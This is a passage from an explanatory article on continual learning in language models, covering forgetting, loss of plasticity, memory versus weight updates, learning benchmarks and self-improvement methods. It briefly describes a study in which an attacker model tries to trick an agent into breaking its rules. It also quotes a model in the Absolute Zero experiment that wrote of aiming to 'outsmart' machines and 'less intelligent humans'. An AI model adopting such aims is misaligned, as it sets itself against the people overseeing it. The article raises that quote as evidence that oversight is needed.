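$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm gives a low-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not affect the network's answers at first. The algorithm then exempts the new unit from replacement for a while, because its score of zero would otherwise get it replaced next. In the 100-picture test, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

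A simpler method that keeps pulling all weights towards zero also preserved learning on ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well on the scrambled digits, where units continued to die. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network must keep receiving new randomness to stay plastic, but the ImageNet result suggests that this need depends on the problem. They did not test large language models because a systematic study would have needed too many training runs, each costing millions of dollars.

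### Is forgetting curable?

In 2021, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton called forgetting "a severe hindrance" and said that researchers still understood it poorly (*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*). By 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page, Sutton considered forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* reports that he and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop algorithms that learn "without storing or replaying data".

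The 2024 study does not establish that replacing unused units prevents forgetting. On ImageNet, the researchers did not retest the old tasks. In the 100-picture test, the network kept training on the old pictures, so the test could not show whether it would otherwise forget them. Replacing unused units leaves room for new knowledge and avoids some damage, but a unit used for task A can still change when the network trains on task B.

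Another of Sutton's ideas is more directly relevant to forgetting. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which each weight has a learned step size that controls how fast it changes. In the two-weight network, suppose $w_2$ moves 100 times as fast as $w_1$. Training on A then gives about (0.01, 0.99), and training on B lowers $w_1$ to 0 but leaves the output for A at 0.99. The right step sizes would therefore nearly eliminate forgetting in this example without replay. They are hard to find before task B arrives, and nobody has yet shown that an algorithm can do this for a large language model.

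### Learning from its own answers

How a model learns a new task also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers written by people or other models, while reinforcement learning rewards it for its own correct answers.

They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared versions that did equally well on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as before on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming. The models trained by imitation lost much more, and in mathematics even a small gain on the new task came with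 a sharp drop on the unrelated tests.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the original model gave to answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. It is zero if nothing has changed.

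To limit the computation needed, the researchers studied this in a small network that judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives probabilities of 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "9". Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it might move these to about 74%, 25% and 1%, a divergence of 0.43 from the original. If the network is instead trained to imitate answers that happen to use "8" for every even digit, it might end at 1%, 98% and 1%, a divergence of 2.7. Both versions are right 99% of the time, but imitation has changed the network much more.

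In this small test, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot a separate task, recognising clothes. In the language models it explained 71%. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well. Even when the researchers scaled each weight's movement by its importance, as elastic weight consolidation does, the distance explained only 58% of the variation in the small test.

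When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the answers that would change the small network least, it forgot even less through imitation than through reinforcement learning. A network that imitated one trained by reinforcement learning also forgot no more than the network it imitated. Reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from training on answers the model already tends to give.

That also limits the method, because a model that has never seen a new employee's eight-digit phone number has about one chance in 100 million of guessing it, so it would almost never receive the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also do not know why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities, or whether their results hold for the largest models.

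### The wrong problem?

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field exaggerated the problem of forgetting by spending years on small networks and long series of tasks. Wider networks tend to forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights. Previous training on a large body of data also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models. Lampinen also points out that developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage destroyed the results of the last.

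The last point is weaker than it looks, because developers often try to prevent forgetting between stages. For example, OpenAI mixed the original kind of training into its reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A few stages are also a much easier test than 2,000 tasks.

Direct evidence from larger models is mixed. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes models with 405 million and 10 billion weights that learned from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old text, as long as training included a little of it. But the survey also cites a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more. They may have had more ability to lose. Another study found that training on a series of new tasks weakened models' safety training as well as their general ability.

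Some of this loss may be superficial. Hou and colleagues describe "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented it. Lampinen cites similar findings from other networks, where retraining only the final layer restored much of the old performance.

Lampinen is also less worried about the loss of plasticity. He notes that common techniques reduce it, and that some researchers attribute it to artificial experiments in which one task suddenly replaces another. That explanation does not fit all the evidence, since Dohare and colleagues saw the same decline in a test whose inputs changed only one bit at a time.

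Lampinen thinks the larger gap between people and machines is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will learn a new one faster, and the new one may improve her understanding of the others. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. They can often pick up a task from their context, but there is no general method for applying what they learned to later tasks. Preventing forgetting would not solve this, because a network can remember two tasks perfectly and still get no help from them in learning a third.

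Lampinen suspects that the sharp division between context and weights may be part of the cause. The brain learns over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and its memory systems overlap in time, whereas a language model learns in one way within a task and in a completely separate way during training. He thinks combining existing methods may be enough to bridge the two, or the design may have to change more fundamentally. He adds that a model might still make discoveries in a field even if it learns that field less efficiently than a mathematician would.

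## How well can models keep learning after release?

Researchers have tried two ways to bridge the gap between context and weights. One keeps the weights frozen and stores experience in the harness, as when the expense assistant saved the note "month first". The other changes the weights while the model is in use. Several groups compared the two in 2026, and which worked better depended on what changed from one task to the next.

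### Learning with frozen weights

Agents that learn this way differ mainly in what they save. The simplest keep the whole transcript of an attempt, and others have the model write a short lesson. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved its skills as small programs it could run again. Transcripts keep every detail but soon fill the context, and summarizing to save space risks dropping something important. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study in which compacting the context lost 60% of the facts in it.

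They tested written lessons on 97 banking tasks, in which an agent helps a simulated customer and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Every agent could search the documents and did all the tasks four times. The agents with memory also wrote a rule after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

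When told only whether it had succeeded, an agent with memory that used Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory. With corrections, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory failed all four times. Corrections also raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model benefited from the other's rules. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from reading Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet gained 6.6 from reading Mistral's.

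Tablan and colleagues were testing their own company's memory system. A bigger problem is that the same tasks came back each time, so an agent that had received the correct actions could follow them on its next attempt. On the first pass, agents with memory did no better than those without, although they were already saving lessons from other tasks. This suggests the lessons helped mainly when the same task returned.

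### Methods that change the weights

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, trains a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage and writes down what follows from it. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the notes, then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to the most correct answers, so the model learns to write notes that are good to train on.

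In a test, a model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, hardly better than before training. When it also trained on notes it had written itself, it answered 47.0% correctly, slightly more than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But judging each set of notes requires training and testing a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this size. The model also did worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

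Sparse memory finetuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues published later in 2025, tries to prevent this forgetting by changing very few weights. Part of the network is a large table of memory slots, and the model uses only a few of them for each word it reads. To teach the model a new fact, the algorithm changes only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text.

Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts in three ways and then tested it on unrelated factual questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% when they trained a small add-on module, and by only 11% when they used sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts about equally well each way. However, sparse memory finetuning only works on models built with a table of memory slots, which most language models don't have.

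Self-distillation uses a model's ability to learn from its context to teach its own weights. The model attempts a task. A second copy, the teacher, then sees the same task with some hindsight added, such as the error message or a successful attempt. The algorithm trains the first copy to choose its words as the teacher would, by reducing

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,\,h,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

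Here $x$ is the task, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt before word $t$, and $h$ is the hindsight given only to the teacher. KL is the divergence Shenfeld and colleagues used to measure forgetting.

Suppose the expense assistant is about to write a date and gives an 80% probability to starting with the day. The teacher, which has the error message in its input, gives this 5%. The divergence at that word is about 1.9, so training changes the assistant's choice. The two copies mostly agree on the rest of the form, so training changes little there. The assistant therefore learns where it went wrong, whereas an ordinary reward would indicate only that the whole claim had failed. But the teacher is the same model, so it can pass on only what it can learn from the error message.

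Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on its input. TTT-E2E, from late 2025, is a version for long documents. The model keeps only the most recent text in view, but it continues to train on predicting the next word as it reads, which stores information from the earlier text in some of its weights. With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the text about as well as a model that keeps the whole text in view, and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in the document.

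Most methods of this kind undo their changes before the next document or task. Hou and colleagues count such an update as continual learning only if it persists and affects later behaviour.

Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, would make the division between context and weights that Lampinen criticised less sharp. Ali Behrouz and colleagues treat a network as parts that learn at different speeds. The fastest change with almost every word, and the slowest hold long-term knowledge. Their test model, Hope, had 1.3 billion weights and averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against about 52% for a standard model of the same size. Those scores measure general ability, so they give little evidence about how well Hope would learn over months of use.

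### Comparing context and weights

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two approaches under the same conditions. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, and 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a software library, organising files through an application's commands, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting database queries. The tasks in each setting shared one environment, so what an agent learned from one task could help with the next. The researchers ran the tasks in each setting in five orders.

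For each task, the agent made 16 separate attempts, and its score was the share of them that succeeded. It then learned from those attempts and could practise the task further before moving on. Each score therefore measured what the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

The agents with memory kept transcripts of past attempts in their context. Those that learned in their weights trained a small add-on module, by self-distillation or by a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average of all $k$ attempts:

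$$A_i = r_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets $1-0.25=0.75$ and each failure gets $-0.25$. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If every attempt fails, all the values are zero and the agent learns nothing.

The table gives the average success rate over the four settings. For the agents with transcripts, it shows the rate under the best of four rules for choosing which transcripts to keep.

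| Training after release | Without past transcripts | With past transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Transcripts alone helped far more than either kind of training alone. Adding reinforcement learning to the best rule raised the average by another 2.2 points, but the standard errors of the two averages are 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the difference could be chance. A different rule, which kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, gives better evidence that the combination helps. Adding reinforcement learning to that rule raised the average by 6.3 points and improved results on all 20 sequences of tasks.

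The agents with transcripts worked faster because they no longer had to find out how each environment was organised. But they also skipped checks that the new task needed. In one example, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. It requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and submitted its work without reviewing the requests. An agent that had also been trained with reinforcement learning worked out the right amount and checked the requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task, compared with 10 for the agent with transcripts alone.

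Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that the extra checks caused the extra successes. In one database task, the original agent tested a query before submitting in every attempt and the agent with transcripts never did, but every attempt failed.

### Why other comparisons disagree

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Their agent, based on a model with 8 billion weights, had to follow several rules at once while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The agent faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The attacker had up to three tries in each scenario and learned from the results.

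Before any learning, the agent resisted 27.2% of the attacks. With feedback from past attacks in its context, it resisted 24.1%, which is no improvement. After self-distillation into its weights, it resisted 75.2% across all 100 scenarios, but it had trained on all of them by then. On scenarios it had not yet met, the self-distilled agent averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for the agent that used context. Self-distillation also caused about half as much forgetting.

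The nature of the task helps explain the difference. A database's layout stays the same, so a transcript that shows where the customer records are will help every time, but an attacker can drop a trick the agent has seen and try another. Fallah and colleagues also point out that the attacker needs only one gap, while the agent must keep every rule, and new scenarios combine the rules in new ways. A list of old attacks does little to prepare the agent. The agent needs a general habit of putting its instructions first, and in this test it acquired that habit through training.

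The two studies also allowed different amounts of practice. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, each starting from the same state. This is easy in a copy of a software project but impossible with a real customer who has already left. Fallah and colleagues therefore ruled out GRPO and let each scenario play out only once. To make up for the limited data, they reused recent attempts. Self-distillation reached 45.3% when the agent could train on an attempt only until the next update, and 75.2% when attempts stayed available for up to 50 updates.

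Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods under four kinds of change. They measured forgetting by

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}\big)$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on stage $j$ after learning stage $i$, and $K$ is the number of stages. If a model scores 70% on finance just after studying it and 40% after going on to biology, finance contributes −30 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues' main score has no such term, because it never returns to old tasks.

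In the first test, an 8-billion-weight model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model learned biology. So a model can forget even when its weights don't change, because new instructions can replace old ones. A form of self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above the starting score in all three subjects.

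The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-distillation lowered that score more, from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned less than GEPA but was the only weight-training method that learned new facts without losing old ones.

In the third test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The link between report and share price is weak, so a correct answer is often luck. Training with GRPO reinforced lucky guesses, and the model got worse. With self-distillation, its accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%, although few future years were left to test by the end.

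In the last test, an agent worked in an imitation of Gmail, carrying out chains of actions in which each action depended on the one before. Notes raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, and to 6.7% on ten-step chains. This test cannot show which method is better, because the two used different models and different lessons.

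| What changes | What worked best | Study |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in a stable environment | Transcripts plus reinforcement learning | Mirtaheri and colleagues |
| New rules and an adapting attacker | Self-distillation into the weights | Fallah and colleagues |
| A new subject at each stage | Self-distillation into the weights | Harrington and colleagues |
| Some facts, while others stay the same | New instructions for learning the changes, GRPO for keeping the rest | Harrington and colleagues |
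| A weak and noisy trend | Self-distillation into the weights | Harrington and colleagues |

The studies in the table use "self-distillation" to mean different things. In Fallah and colleagues' study, the teacher is given feedback on the attempt. In Harrington and colleagues' version, the teacher is the model as it was before the current stage, so training pulls the student back towards that earlier version. This helps preserve old skills, but it is harmful when old facts have become wrong. All three studies used fairly small models, and the results may differ for the largest ones.

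### Testing whether an agent has learned

The Continual Learning Exam, published in October 2026, tests much stronger models on longer work. It has 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels of increasing difficulty, for a total of 600, and the agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old processor design. The agent lists the bugs that later versions fixed, investigates one of them, adapts the repairs, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers who own older chips.

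The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The models' weights were frozen, but an agent's stored notes and skills carried over from one task to the next. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission for each. When it could revise a failed submission once after feedback, it passed 47.7% and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. The median improvement from feedback and revision was 5.3 points. It is unclear how much of this was learning, since a second try would probably have helped even without feedback.

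The 47.7% also makes the agent look weaker than it was on the levels it reached, because a single failure locks the rest of a task and the locked levels count as failures. The published figures imply that Opus 5 attempted 378 levels in the second trial and passed 286 of them, or 76%. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had the same 76% chance at every level. On average, it would pass

$$\frac{0.76+0.76^2+0.76^3+0.76^4+0.76^5}{5}\approx 47\%$$

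of all levels and finish about 25% of the tasks. Opus 5's results are almost the same. This doesn't prove that it learned nothing, because later levels have longer checklists and learning may have made up for the extra difficulty. But the overall score cannot tell the two apart.

The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same six models, agents passed an average of 28.2% of levels with revision in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but so may better handling of tools and files. Grading also adds some noise. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria, and an average level has about 27 criteria. If errors are spread evenly, the grader disagrees with people nearly once per submission, and a single failed criterion is enough to fail a level.

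The CLE Team say that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate run in which the agent's memory is reset before each task. CL-Bench, which Parth Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, makes such a comparison by running the same model with and without its accumulated experience and measuring the difference. An agent that scores 20% without memory and 40% with it has gained 20 points, while one that scores 46% and 48% has gained only 2, despite its higher final score.

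Mirtaheri and colleagues adopted this measure and reported that on CL-Bench, a plain history of past attempts could outperform systems designed for memory. Tests of an elaborate memory system should therefore compare it with a plain history as well as with no memory.

### Would a longer context be enough?

If transcripts work so well, a model with a large enough context might never need to change its weights. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues against this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, but first gives the case for it. Models learn very inefficiently during training, but developers spread the cost of training over billions of conversations. Models learn quickly within a conversation, and they are getting better at it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, so if six months of experience fitted into the context, the model could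 learn the job there.

The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a less ambitious version of continual learning that combines long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation. It argues that training on a day's experience usually either causes catastrophic forgetting or provides too little useful data to change the model much. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that models could use idle time to connect new information with what they already have. It also answers the objection that some knowledge is hard to put into words, saying that a harness could store such knowledge as the model's internal representations instead of as text.

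Patel's main objection is that context takes up too much memory. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. All its weights together take up 140 gigabytes and came from training on 15 trillion tokens, so they hold about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less. By his estimate, an hour of video is about a million tokens. Six months of work, at 1,000 hours, would then need

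$$1{,}000 \times 10^{6} \times 320\text{ kB} = 320\text{ terabytes}$$

for a single user. Text takes far less room than video, and newer designs compress the context, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

He also thinks compression is part of learning. People get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of what happened each day. Some skills also can't be passed on in writing. He compares agents that leave notes for their successors to a series of beginners, each picking up a saxophone for the first time with only the previous beginner's notes.

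But changing the weights usually takes a lot of data, and one user's working day provides little. Patel therefore sees learning on the job and learning from few examples as the same problem. He thinks self-distillation is a promising solution because it lets a model learn from every word of an attempt, without an automatic check of the result. He also offers a more speculative idea called dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its work and practises in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, may beat a human beginner after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game partly because it simulates dozens of moves for each one it plays, but a company is much harder to simulate.

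The experiments partly support both sides. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, transcripts raised the success rate in the simulated laboratory from 15.6% to 53.2%, so an agent can learn at least some practical procedures from written experience. But their best rule stored successful attempts until the context was full and then added no more, so the agent could learn nothing further from new tasks through its context. A larger context would delay this, but for how long depends on how much of the experience is worth keeping.

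In the longest sequence, 44 database tasks, reinforcement learning without transcripts did about as well as the best set of transcripts (33.1% and 32.7%). This may mean that updating a model's weights catches up with giving it transcripts as experience accumulates, but this is only one setting, and 44 tasks are too few to predict what would happen over six months of work.

### What companies have released

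At least one widely used model keeps updating its weights after release. Cursor Tab suggests edits to programmers as they type and trains on which suggestions they accept. According to Patel, it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal, so it has plenty of data for one narrow skill. He wrote in June 2026 that no released model had yet learned different things for different users in this way.

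Some start-ups are trying to change that. Engram, where Jessy Lin now works, describes its models on its website as "always training". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with Lin and her colleague Dan Biderman, she says that models' usefulness is now limited mainly by how well they understand new and changing situations, rather than by their intelligence, and that the aim is to build this understanding into the weights. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer to working than most people assume, if they scale to large models.

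The major laboratories still seem to rely on frozen models for general use. The Anthropic and OpenAI products tested in the Continual Learning Exam in October 2026 could keep notes and skills between tasks, but their weights did not change. There is no clear public evidence that any major laboratory has released a general-purpose model that updates its weights as it learns from each user.

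## Can a system learn without people supplying the answers?

A model that updated its weights after every conversation would need a way to tell which of its answers were right, and users rarely say. Paying experts to correct every answer would be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for methods that need less from people. The table shows what people still supply for each method, with ordinary imitation in the first row for comparison.

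| Method | What people still supply | What the algorithm compares the output with |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Tasks, worked solutions and answers | The worked solution |
| Self-supervised prediction | Text, pictures or video | The hidden part of the data |
| Self-play | The rules of a game | The result of the game |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Tasks and a checker | The checker's verdict |
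| Self-set coding tasks | A trained model and software that runs code | The output of the code |
| Majority voting | Questions | The model's own most common answer |

### Learning from text and from games

Language models learn mostly by self-supervised prediction, which also works for pictures and video if the algorithm hides part of each one for the model to predict. A model trained this way learns to imitate its data, including the mistakes. For example, a network trained to predict the next move in amateur chess games will mostly learn to play like an amateur.

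AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. For any position, its network gives a probability $p_a$ to each possible move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores several hundred continuations, and this search produces better probabilities $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the rules determine the true result $z$. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

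$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a$$

The first term is the error in the forecast, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins the queen and raises its probability to 70%. Training moves the network's probability towards 70%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

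AlphaZero began by playing random chess moves against itself. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess suits self-play unusually well because the opponent is always at the right level, each game takes very little computation, and the rules settle the result beyond dispute.

### Tasks that a program can check

Outside games, people usually have to supply the tasks. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, they also supply a way to check the final answer, such as the correct number for a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. The model works out the steps itself, so nobody has to write worked solutions.

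Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model write the tasks as well as solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. A round in which the model has to find a hidden input goes like this:

1. The model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. In one published example, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, keeps a running total, and looks for two totals that differ by the target. It returns the earlier of the two.
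2. The system runs the program twice in Python. It discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise it records the output, which in this case is 1.
3. The model sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. It tries the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures it tries 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are now 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1.
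4. Python runs the program on the model's answer. It isn't the original input, but it gives the right output, so it earns the full reward.
5. The algorithm updates the weights, using rewards for both writing and solving.

The reward for writing a task depends on how often the model solves it. If the model always or never solves the task, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task the model solves once and 0.5 for one it solves four times.

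A coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2% to 50.4% in this way. The best comparable model trained on human-written tasks scored 48.6%. Most of the improvement was in maths, where the model's score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written maths problems.

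The name "Absolute Zero" describes only the reinforcement learning. The models had already trained on a vast amount of human text and code, and could write programs before the first round. People also designed the kinds of task, the filters and the rewards. Learning to write better tasks contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained another 7-billion-weight model only to solve tasks, it averaged 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when they trained it to both write and solve them.

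A system that learns without a teacher may still need oversight, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method does. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, removed the checker too. Their model answers each question 64 times. The algorithm treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. They trained a maths model with 7 billion weights on the questions of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, without showing it the answers. Its score on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The same method lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 29.1% to 27.7%.

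To see when voting helps, suppose the model answers the same yes-or-no question many times, and each answer is independently right with a fixed probability. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Number of answers | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

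Training on the majority's answer will usually push the model towards the truth in the first case and away from it in the second. These percentages apply to a single question. A model that averages 60% on an exam may be right 90% of the time on some questions and 20% on others, and voting would tend to make it surer of its answers to both kinds of question.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound. If the model is right with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, a majority of $m$ votes is wrong with probability at most

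$$e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If the model is right with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$, the majority vote is right with at most that probability. More votes make the result more stable, but they can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer. The model also can't generally detect the problem without outside help, because agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one.

Voting worked on the AIME even though the model was usually wrong at first. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the right answer can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common. Wrong answers were widely scattered, and Zuo and colleagues found that at the start the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 3 and eight attempts give 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The algorithm wrongly rewards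 the three attempts that gave 2 but correctly gives the other five nothing.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only answer the model learns to repeat in this example is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to correct it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and using the rest of the votes to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a simple majority vote discards the information in the other attempts, a loss that matters most on hard problems.

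In one test, a smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above the score of its initial majority vote, because better answers led to better votes. The gains shrank on harder problems, from 45 points at the easiest of five levels to 17 at the hardest. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, so some of the gain in such experiments may come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

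### Checking has to be more reliable than producing

To improve itself, a model needs a check that is better than its first attempt. AlphaZero's search finds better moves than its network's first guess, and running a program in Python is more reliable than having a language model predict the output. Proof checkers play the same role in mathematics, and they checked some of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. For most questions, the easiest checker to obtain is the model itself.

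Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from checking its own work. Their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}=J(\text{answers that pass the check})-J(\text{all answers})$$

where $J$ is the average score. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right. It then checks its answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 67% are right, so the gap is 27 points, and training on those answers could help. If it had accepted half of each kind, 40% of the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be zero.

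On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model Song and colleagues tested, even one with 72 billion weights that answered 41% correctly. If a model hasn't learned who won a race in 1931, it has little to check its guess against. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, since checking only requires looking for repeated numbers, but only the largest models could do even that reliably. For one of them, 9% of all solutions were right, compared with 26% of those that passed its own check.

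Models trained with more computing power had a larger gap as a share of the possible improvement, at least for some ways of checking answers. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the gap shrank almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on primary-school maths, at a similar rate for models of every size tested. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct ones. Some of the first-round improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format rather than from getting better at maths.

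*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a worse outcome, in which a model's flawed reflection strengthens its false beliefs. It adds that models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is.

### Can a closed system create information?

Song and colleagues say that endless improvement is unrealistic because the process introduces no additional information. This argument can be made exact. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the training data, and $G$ whatever the model generates after training. The world affects $G$ only through $D$, so

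$$I(W;G)\le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the training text contains no clue to a stranger's birthday, the model can write about her for a year and still not learn it.

But this measure ignores how much computation it takes to work a fact out. It counts a fact as available as soon as the data determine it, even if deriving it would take centuries. The number 2,021 determines its prime factors, 43 and 47, so finding them adds no information in this sense. The same is true of a 1,000-digit number that nobody can factor. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but knowing the rules doesn't make anyone a strong player. Training enabled AlphaZero to use some of the consequences of those rules when choosing moves.

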